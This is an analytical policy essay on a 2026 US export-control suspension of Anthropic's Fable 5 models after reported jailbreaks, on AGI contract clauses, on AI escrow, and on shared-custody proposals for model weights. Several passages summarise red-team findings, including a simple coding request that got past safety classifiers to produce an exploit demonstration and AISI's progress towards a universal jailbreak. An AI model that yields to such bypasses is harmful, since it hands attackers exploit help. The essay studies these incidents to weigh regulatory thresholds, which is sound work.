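The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The directive's legal basis included a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

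President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. But Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau that oversees export controls, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that the rules required none (S&P Global, 2026).

### The nationality check

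The directive allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens, but the company suspended access for everyone. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that it did so because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

An IP address roughly shows where someone is, and a payment card shows where they bank, but neither establishes citizenship. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Passport checks could have worked, but Anthropic would have had to run them on a Friday evening for a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

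An imperfect check would not have satisfied the order either. If a service had three million foreign users and its check wrongly passed 1% of them, it would still admit 30,000 people whom the order barred. Anthropic refused everyone, as NVIDIA's key-release design does when evidence is missing. The directive did not bar American users, so each American's loss of access was a false refusal.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by making access depend on whether an organisation was on an approved list in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of approved companies and federal agencies at over 100. A developer can verify that a customer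 is a particular company much more easily than it can verify the citizenship of everyone who logs in.

### What the Amazon report showed

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried weaker models, and several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

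Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she described the technique as little more than asking the model to "fix this code". She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents, since defenders need models to answer such questions. More than 100 security experts asked the government to withdraw the controls. But Moussouris said she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, according to Techzine. Most of the signatories were presumably relying on her reading and Anthropic's, which makes their number weaker evidence against the controls than it seems.

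Anthropic's technical case is strong but has two gaps. The company did not say in its announcement how much guidance it gave the weaker models, and a model can confirm a flaw much more easily when a tester points it to the right code. The exploit demonstration is also a problem, because Anthropic lists exploit development in a later post among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard, the safeguards apparently failed in that one case, even if an attacker gained nothing that a weaker model couldn't provide.

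Officials described something much more serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* summarises a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the workaround. The basis for that suspicion was unclear. If it was correct, officials had a good reason to hurry that the Amazon report alone didn't give them.

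David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the flaw or pausing access. People close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in the first call, that executives were in touch within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

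The published evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Nobody has published a result showing that the technique gave attackers anything new, although officials may have had intelligence they could not share. The argument about conduct rests mostly on anonymous and contradictory accounts. It is also little help in judging the danger, because a company would have told officials that the flaw was minor whether it was right or overconfident.

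### Two government testers

Britain's AISI had separately tested Fable 5's safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a post by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team. Within a few hours of getting access, the team had a way of prompting the model past its safeguards (a jailbreak) that produced malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team sometimes succeeded over several steps in which the model used software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

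On its face, AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak was more worrying than the Amazon finding. It is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but harder to reconcile with the company's claim on 12 June that the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced only benign responses or minor findings. There is no public evidence that AISI's work influenced the directive, although some early coverage connected the two.

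The American tester, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated both the original and the repaired safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the suspension. But it was Anthropic that reported this judgement to the public, and it had an interest in doing so. Safeguards that are strong overall can also still have a dangerous gap.

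CAISI, which already tested new models for the government, might have helped most on 12 June, before the letter went out. But Gizmodo reported in the week of the release that the White House was curbing CAISI's work.

### A trigger without a threshold

Officials acted on a claim that somebody had jailbroken Fable 5. The existence of a jailbreak is nearly useless as a trigger condition, because probably every model on the market has been jailbroken. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, and AISI had reported its own jailbreak before Amazon made its first call. Officials needed a measure of how severe a jailbreak was, and neither the industry nor the government had agreed on one.

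Amazon had a written report, but Anthropic said that the government gave it only verbal evidence and that the directive contained no specific details. By that evening, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It had the models, logs and staff to test the claim quickly, but it first had to find out what the claim was.

It is not clear how many independent sources the government had. Anthropic understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak. Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials, and Fox Business reports that these companies had also found a workaround. The calls were good corroboration if each company had tested Fable 5 independently. But if the five were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's work, all the calls relied on the same evidence, just as Bybit's three signers relied on the same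 false screen. Officials could have settled this by asking each company what it had tested itself, and perhaps they did.

Amazon called on Thursday evening, and the directive arrived early on Friday evening, less than a day later.

### How such a power could be abused

Nothing public suggests that Amazon exaggerated its findings or acted in bad faith. It is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. But other people could exploit a power that is used this quickly after a private warning, without forging anything.

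A competitor could report a real bypass and leave out that the same prompt works on its own model. Someone could also withhold a jailbreak until the week of a rival's launch or share sale. Such a report might be entirely true, so checking its authenticity would not help. An official would have to ask what the reporter had left out, which is difficult with only an afternoon to decide.

An official who receives the report has incentives similar to those of an employee reading an emergency data request. The official may be blamed for an attack after ignoring a true warning, but can defend acting on a weak one as caution. If people who report dangers face no penalty for overstating them, the incentives on both sides make suspension more likely.

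Honest mistakes can be enough to get a safe model suspended. Suppose ten companies test each new model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is too dangerous to leave online. If any one of them can trigger a suspension (a 1-of-10 scheme), the most alarmed company decides for everyone, and a safe model has a 40% chance of being suspended. If officials require two companies to reach the same conclusion separately, the chance falls to about 9%.

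Requiring a second report would slow the response to a real danger, but an outside laboratory could test the reported prompt on Fable 5 and several older models within hours. Such a test would have addressed the central dispute in June, and it would also expose a report that left out the comparison with older models.

### Scoring a jailbreak

After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A scorer rates a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the ratings.

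- **Capability gain:** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example if no repair is available soon, but not lower.

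The published facts about the Amazon report give a rough score.

| Question | Published facts | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and produced the same demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique found several vulnerabilities | Above zero |
| Ease of weaponisation | A simple request was enough, though it yielded only one exploit demonstration | Moderate to high |
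| Discoverability | Defenders make similar requests every day | High |

On Anthropic's account, the first row scores zero, which makes the report CJS-0. If officials were right that the technique unlocked abilities other models lacked, the other rows would count, and the same report could score quite high. A disagreement over whether the first row scores zero or one could therefore decide whether anybody needs to act. This makes the scale fragile, but it also shows which question to test first.

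Another weakness of the first question is that Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. In one of its examples, a jailbreak that finds the software flaw Log4Shell counts as severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, and as zero today, when every scanner can. This is sensible for a single finding. But a dangerous ability can stop counting just because several companies have released it, as can also happen with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models.

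Who does the scoring also matters. Anthropic tested the weaker models itself and had much to gain from a score of zero, while a rival might have the opposite interest. A shared scale makes their disagreement easier to see, but a neutral body still needs to run the comparison.

The draft has had little visible effect since. Anthropic invited criticism and opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks. A later system card covering Mythos 5.1, a successor model, links to the draft (Anthropic). There is no clear public sign that another developer or the government has adopted it.

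### The federal framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an order meant to govern cases like this. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

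According to Fox Business, officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the order. But the framework did not exist yet, and the order provides for review before a release, not withdrawal afterwards. The Commerce Department therefore used export law, which has no threshold designed for jailbreaks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) suggests that Congress may want to consider how the suspension affects companies' willingness to comply with the voluntary scheme.

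The administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Sources told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that the framework applies only to closed models and that the White House had not put any single agency in charge. Five Democratic senators had written to ask for the criteria and the basis of the action against Anthropic. In September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

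Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, as it does in developers' own safety tests, but is much harder to justify for the threshold and the procedure. A company outside the scheme can't comply with a rule it has never seen, and the public can't tell whether officials apply the same rule to every company. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that its powers to do so are set out in a published law.

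Leaving out open models is also odd, because nobody can reverse their release and only a review beforehand could work. The framework does cover models that a government could still suspend after a mistake.

Companies are treating the voluntary scheme as nearly compulsory. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another suspension makes refusal unrealistic. In late September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment, and the phrase "morally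 binding" in the headline suggests that it has little legal force.

### Fixing the threshold before the emergency

Other governments have begun to decide in advance what counts as an AI emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several approaches. Chinese guidelines define four levels of incident severity. The European Union's code of practice gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours to report safety incidents.

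These deadlines determine when a company must report to the government, but not when the government may switch a model off. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make if-then commitments compulsory. They point to a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that can halt development or release. A government could set similar lines for failed safeguards. A yellow line might require the developer to block the reported technique within a day, and a red line might permit a suspension.

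American proposals focus on the government's powers. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such rules. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, under a transparent process set by law.

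With a threshold fixed beforehand, everyone would have known which fact to establish, and anyone reporting a danger would have had to supply evidence of that fact instead of a general warning. Officials would still have had to find out whether the Amazon technique was dangerous. The main drawback of a written rule is that it can miss unforeseen dangers. A power to act outside the rule could cover that gap if it expired quickly.

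### Mistaken suspension and mistaken release

The suspension caused harm whether or not the report had merit. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Moussouris and her co-signatories argued that the suspension deprived defenders of tools they needed to find flaws before attackers did. Allied governments learned that the US government could cut off their access without warning, which strengthened calls in Europe to build independent models.

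Mythos 5's users had a particular grievance, because their version already lacked most of the safeguards that the Amazon technique bypassed, so the technique gave them nothing new. Anthropic had vetted them for defensive work, and they lost most of the benefit of that vetting for at least two weeks.

Some disruption continued after the shutdown ended. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. If Anthropic was right about the report, the classifier is disrupting honest users' work while preventing almost no harm.

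Wrongly leaving a model online can be much worse than wrongly suspending it, because officials can restore a suspended model but cannot undo an attack on a hospital or a power grid. Criminals can also still use a vulnerability they found before the shutdown. Officials were right to give this possibility a lot of weight, and it can justify acting on thin evidence.

To see how thin, let *S* be the cost of each day of suspension, *H* the daily harm from leaving a truly dangerous model online, and *q* the probability that the report is right about the danger. Suspending the model is worthwhile when

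q × H > S, or q > S / H.

If the harm would be 20 times the loss from suspending the model, officials should suspend it once they think there is more than a 5% chance that the report is right. At 10%, each day of suspension prevents an expected 2 units of harm and causes a loss of 1, so they should suspend it. If tests on weaker models lower the probability to 1% two days later, another day would prevent only 0.2 units of harm and still cause a loss of 1, so they should lift the suspension.

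In this example, the two justified days produce a net gain of 2 units. Keeping the controls for a further 16 days, to match the length of the June suspension, produces a net loss of 12.8. The figures are invented, but they show that a hasty suspension can be reasonable while a long one on the same evidence is not. Officials who had only a few hours on 12 June may have made a defensible choice. Leaving Fable 5 offline until the end of the month is harder to defend, unless they had evidence they have not published.

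If a suspension expired after, say, 72 hours, officials would have to show an independent test result before renewing it. A dishonest competitor would also have less reason to raise a false alarm, since one call could no longer shut down a rival for weeks. The low threshold would still let a competitor shut down a rival for three days, so officials would need to record who raised each alarm and how it turned out.

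## Contracts that release technology on an event: the OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause and software escrow

Companies that license technology to each other can agree in advance on what will end or extend their rights. Officials had not agreed on such conditions before they suspended Fable 5. But a written condition helps only if both sides can tell when it has been met. From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. The companies disagreed about what would count as AGI and how close it was, though there is no public sign that anyone forged evidence of it. Software escrow, an older kind of contract, uses more ordinary conditions, such as bankruptcy, and has a procedure for disputed claims.

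### The original clause

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to pay for its computing by licensing what it called "pre-AGI technologies". The deal was to exclude AGI itself. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

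OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI. In a description from around November 2023, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI said that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, explains that Microsoft could have kept using existing models after a declaration but risked losing later ones, presumably including their weights. Microsoft otherwise had access through 2030, according to The Information, and its executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

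The exclusion was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the control of OpenAI's board, which belonged to a non-profit whose mission was to make AGI benefit everyone. But the board alone verified whether AGI had been achieved, and it could choose its own evidence. American law on emergency data requests similarly depends on what the company receiving the request believes about the emergency.

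### The $100 billion definition

The companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI capped those investors' returns and had set the first-round cap at 100 times the money invested. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 aimed for a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion. The $100 billion threshold would therefore have protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could plausibly pay Microsoft most of the return it hoped for.

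Accounts differ on how this test related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as a requirement on top of outperforming humans, which would make an early declaration harder. Ticong describes them as a separate trigger that could have cut Microsoft off from later models even without a declaration. The Decoder also cites a source who claimed that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI, which would have left the clause with little effect before then.

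Profit already earned is much easier to verify than AGI, because an auditor can count it. But the reported test was whether OpenAI's systems *could* generate the money, so the evidence would have been a forecast. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. Profit is also a poor measure of AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in an unremarkable chatbot, and a system that outperformed most workers might earn little if several rivals sold equally good ones.

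### Leverage without a declaration

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain from denying that it had arrived. Fortune (2025) describes the OpenAI board's sole power to decide as possible leverage for changing or ending Microsoft's rights, and says Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. OODA Loop, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Both men may have held these views sincerely, even though the views suited their companies' interests.

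OpenAI could benefit from the clause without using it. To take invented figures, if Microsoft had thought there was a 10% chance each year of a declaration that would cost it $50 billion, removing that risk would have been worth up to $5 billion a year to Microsoft, and OpenAI could have asked for better terms in return. A doubtful trigger can therefore be valuable to the party that controls it. Microsoft also had leverage. In June 2025, The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding approval of OpenAI's restructuring plan because it wanted the clause removed.

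### The revisions of October 2025 and April 2026

The first settlement kept the clause but reduced its consequences. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft therefore no longer risked losing the weights of commercial models because of a declaration.

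Microsoft's rights to some weights still depended on the trigger. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop OpenAI's systems, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. That category generally excluded model weights but included models intended only for research or internal use. This exception could matter a great deal, because a developer's most capable model may be unreleased.

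A declaration would also have benefited Microsoft by lifting limits on computing power. Until AGI was declared, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself, it had to keep those models within the limits. They were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so this was probably a weak incentive.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they replaced the arrangement. Microsoft announced that its licence to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause is dead, and The Decoder reports that the deal eliminated it. The immediate cause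 was apparently that OpenAI planned to sell through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract.

| Terms | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to AGI and reportedly to later models, presumably including weights | Models Microsoft already had |
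| October 2025 | OpenAI declared, and a panel verified | Exclusivity, revenue share, research rights (to 2030 at most) and weights of internal or research-only models | Rights to other models and their weights through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody, according to press reports | Nothing that the companies announced | Non-exclusive rights to models and products through 2032, and payments through 2030 |

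The April announcement does not mention research rights, so it is unclear what happened to Microsoft's rights to internal models.

### What a panel can settle

The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, which would gain from a declaration of AGI. It could have rejected a declaration based on a few impressive demonstrations, which the board alone might have accepted. But the panel could only verify a declaration, so it could not have acted if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it.

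The panel would also have needed good evidence. Only OpenAI could have given it access to an unreleased model, and members would have needed to run their own tests instead of all relying on OpenAI's report.

A vague definition is harder to fix. Soon after the October deal, The Decoder criticized the companies in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* for publishing no clear definition, criteria or names of panel members. Even the published descriptions of AGI differ. The 2019 contract requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable *work*, whereas OpenAI's public definition, according to Fortune, requires it to at least match humans at most economically valuable *cognitive tasks*. A system that equals office workers but can't do physical jobs such as boiler repair might meet the second definition but not the first.

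The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose a system outperforms people in jobs that account for 55% of wages but only 40% of working hours. Two experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system does most economically valuable work, because one counts wages and the other counts hours. More testing would not resolve their disagreement, which is about what the contract means, and AI expertise is not much help with that.

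Vagueness can also encourage premature declarations. Suppose a verified declaration is worth $10 billion to the company making it, and a rejected one costs it $2 billion in legal fees and damaged relationships. If *p* is the chance that the panel agrees, declaring pays when

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 2, or p > 1/6.

If the definition is so loose that the panel has a 50% chance of approving a premature declaration, the declaration has an expected value of $4 billion. If a precise definition cuts that chance to 5%, the same declaration loses $1.4 billion on average. A panel therefore deters false claims much better when the contract gives it something definite to verify. But a company can train its model for a definite test, just as it can prepare for the safety tests that precede a release.

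### Dates in place of events

The April terms avoid these problems by using dates. Neither company can plausibly make a false claim that 2032 has arrived, and neither needs an expert to check. Time-lock encryption has the same advantage.

Because Microsoft's licence ends on a fixed date, it will still run for four more years if OpenAI builds a system in 2028 that outperforms people at nearly everything. That is convenient for two companies that want predictable income, but it abandons the clause's original purpose of treating AGI differently from ordinary products. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the litigator Tyler Whitmer called the public's loss of exclusive non-profit control over AGI a "poignant loss". He was discussing OpenAI's restructuring as a whole, and he also thought that state attorneys general had won important concessions on safety.

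Under the October terms, Microsoft's research rights would end when AGI was declared or after 2030, whichever came first. A false declaration at the start of 2026 would therefore have ended them five years early, while one at the start of 2030 would have gained OpenAI only a year. A final date limits what either side can gain by misjudging or misrepresenting the event, but still gives the event some effect. It works less well when the event matters most near the deadline.

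The parties can still rewrite a contract that uses dates or panels. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote theirs twice in about six months. Anyone outside the two companies who relied on the AGI clause to keep powerful systems away from a large investor had no say in either revision.

### How software escrow works

Software escrow deals with a more common worry, that a supplier will disappear and leave its customers with a product nobody can maintain. The supplier places its source code in escrow to guard against this. Companies now sell the same service for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes deposits of model weights, training data, prompts, settings and login credentials. Codekeeper sells escrow, so its page is evidence of what customers can buy, but not of how well the service works or how many customers have bought it.

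A software escrow contract is between a depositor (usually the supplier), a beneficiary (usually the customer) and a neutral agent that holds the deposit. It lists what the depositor must hand over, how often the depositor must update it and which events permit a release. The beneficiary gets a right to use the material to keep its own system running, but does not own the material.

An escrow agent has to check the deposit as well as the trigger. A supplier could deposit incomplete files, by mistake or on purpose, and the customer might not find out until the supplier had gone out of business. Clipper's designers faced a similar problem, because their chips could not verify that a sender had supplied a key investigators could use. Codekeeper's cheapest level of verification scans for missing files and checks that the rest are intact. The middle level also tracks changes to the model and its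 training data. At the highest level, engineers try to rebuild and run the whole system in an isolated environment.

For an important model, only the last of these is strong evidence. As Codekeeper points out, files can pass an integrity check and still fail in practice, for instance because the weights are incomplete or the system needs outside data that nobody deposited. Many AI products also run on another company's hosted model. Their suppliers can deposit prompts and settings but not weights they have never held, so the customer might still depend on that company even if the supplier deposits everything it has.

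Codekeeper copies escrow deposits automatically every day, which keeps them current but creates another store of weights and credentials for thieves to target.

### Release events and their evidence

Codekeeper suggests release events ranging from bankruptcy to a decline in the model's performance. The table pairs several of them with evidence that an agent could get without relying on the customer's word.

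| Release event | Independent evidence | Main room for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | A court record or company register | Little, if the contract names the type of filing |
| End of operations | A register, other customers and the supplier's failure to reply | A quiet supplier may still be in business |
| Price rise above a set limit | The old and new price lists | Little |
| Performance below agreed benchmarks | Repeated tests by an outsider | Which tests to use, and whether the customer caused the decline |
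| Change of ownership that disrupts support | A record of the sale | Whether support has really suffered |

The AI-specific release events protect customers from more kinds of harm, but several have the same problem as the AGI clause. Unless the contract defines "sustained degradation" with a numerical threshold and a test, the escrow agent will have to interpret it. A customer could also deliberately cause some events. If a customer stops paying and the supplier then stops maintaining the system, the agent should not treat that as abandonment.

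When a customer asks for a release, Codekeeper notifies the depositor and allows time for a dispute before delivering anything. Codekeeper does not say how long this window lasts or who resolves disputes. A contract can require arbitration, in which the parties agree beforehand to accept a private decision-maker's ruling.

### A false claim of abandonment

Suppose a delivery company uses a small supplier's route-planning model and wants the weights to avoid paying for the service. It falsely tells the escrow agent that the supplier has closed, and attaches screenshots of a dead web page and several unanswered emails. A well-drafted contract would give the agent several chances to stop the release.

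1. The agent compares the claim with the list of release events. A closed business is on the list, so the claim passes.
2. The agent looks for evidence from another source. A company register shows that the supplier is still active, which raises doubt but does not settle the matter, because a company can stop working long before it leaves the register.
3. The agent notifies the supplier, using contact details from the original contract. The supplier replies that it is open and objects to the release. The agent keeps the deposit.
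4. If the customer persists, an arbitrator can ask for payroll records and statements from other customers. The claim fails.

The third step is the most important, and it works because the person who knows the truth can respond. Companies that receive emergency data requests rarely have this advantage because they often can't warn the user first.

A supplier's silence doesn't prove that its business has been abandoned, because a healthy business may also fail to reply if its contact person left last year. Trying several contacts helps only if they don't all come from the same outdated record. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to keep their contact details current, and escrow agents should test those details every year, before anyone makes a claim.

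### A real insolvency

Suppose the supplier really does go bankrupt and its servers shut down the same day. The delivery company files its claim immediately. The agent takes a day to send notice, the contract allows 14 days for an objection, delivery takes another day, and engineers need three more to get the model running. The company is without its route planner for 19 days. If each day costs it $20,000, it loses $380,000, including $280,000 during the objection period.

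The loss could be larger if an insolvency administrator objects to the release. The administrator has to raise money for creditors, and a buyer would pay more for weights that nobody else has. If arbitration takes 60 days, the customer loses another $1.2 million, even if it wins.

To see whether the period is worth its cost, suppose a false release would cost a supplier $10 million and the objection period stops 95% of false claims. Let *f* be the share of claims that are false. Counting both sides' losses equally, the period is worthwhile when

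f × 0.95 × $10 million > (1 − f) × $280,000,

which means when more than about 2.9% of claims are false. An agent that had seen very few false claims might conclude that the period was unnecessary. But customers who know that the supplier will hear about a claim are less likely to make a false one, so the number would probably rise if the agent abolished the notice.

A better contract would set a shorter wait for stronger evidence. If the agent can confirm a bankruptcy from the court's own records, two days may be enough for the supplier or its administrator to point out a mistake, and the wait would cost $40,000. The agent should still wait the full two weeks if the claim rests mainly on unanswered messages.

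The agent could also run the model for the customer during the objection period, without handing over the weights. The customer would lose a few days of service at most, and the agent could switch the model off if the supplier turned out to be still in business. This would cost more than storing files, because the agent would need suitable hardware and a deposit that its engineers had already run successfully.

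## Proposals to divide model weights among governments

A software escrow agent can hold a supplier's weights because both parties trust it, or at least trust the courts that could punish it. Governments that wanted to share control of a very powerful AI model would struggle to find such an agent. Several proposals therefore divide the weights, or the power to run them, among the governments themselves. Nobody has built any of these systems, so the evidence consists of designs and arguments.

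### MacAskill's nine founding members

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that a group of democratic countries develop AGI together. He models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that developed the first global satellite communications network. A central aim is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, which he thinks could lead to a world dictatorship.

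The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would depend on equity. The US would have 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, and 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models on their own. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no vote.

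Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding members. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project day to day.

Two technical safeguards would protect the other members if the US tried to take over. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, perhaps using Shamir's method, so that decryption would require six members. It would also spread its data centres across the founders' territory, with half in the US, and fit them with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. MacAskill includes the divided weights only "if technically feasible". He calls the note work in progress and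 says it is almost certainly wrong in its specifics.

The draft treaty in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision and does not mention the agreement of six founders. If no other country had yet bought any of the 23%, and only equity with voting rights counted, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then approve a release of the weights by itself, although it would still need five other members' parts to decrypt them. Any six of the other founders could decrypt the weights together, but would have far too few votes to authorise doing so.

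The proposal also doesn't say who would verify the reason for a release, such as a claim that an enemy is about to attack, although the treaty provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, whether AGI has arrived. Five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and MacAskill chose them partly because they already share sensitive information. If one false report spread through the alliance and convinced all five, a forger would have to persuade only one more government.

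### Stored weights and running models

Dividing the weights protects them only in storage, because the project must decrypt them somewhere to run the model. Once six members agree to decrypt them, the country hosting the data centre has a working copy on its territory. That country could copy the weights or refuse to stop using them, and the other members could not prevent this by withholding their parts.

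MacAskill's example of the danger is the US seizing the data centres after the project has created AGI. The model would probably be running by then, so divided custody would help little and the other members would have to rely on the kill switches.

Multi-party computation is an exception in principle. *TeeDAO* (2026) describes this method, in which several parties calculate with their shares of a secret without any party seeing the whole. Each party can do additions alone, but multiplications take several rounds of messages between the parties. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer needs five rounds, and a round between distant countries takes a tenth of a second. The model would need 50 seconds to produce each word, not counting the time to transmit the data. This might be tolerable for a few very important questions, but not for a model that millions of people use.

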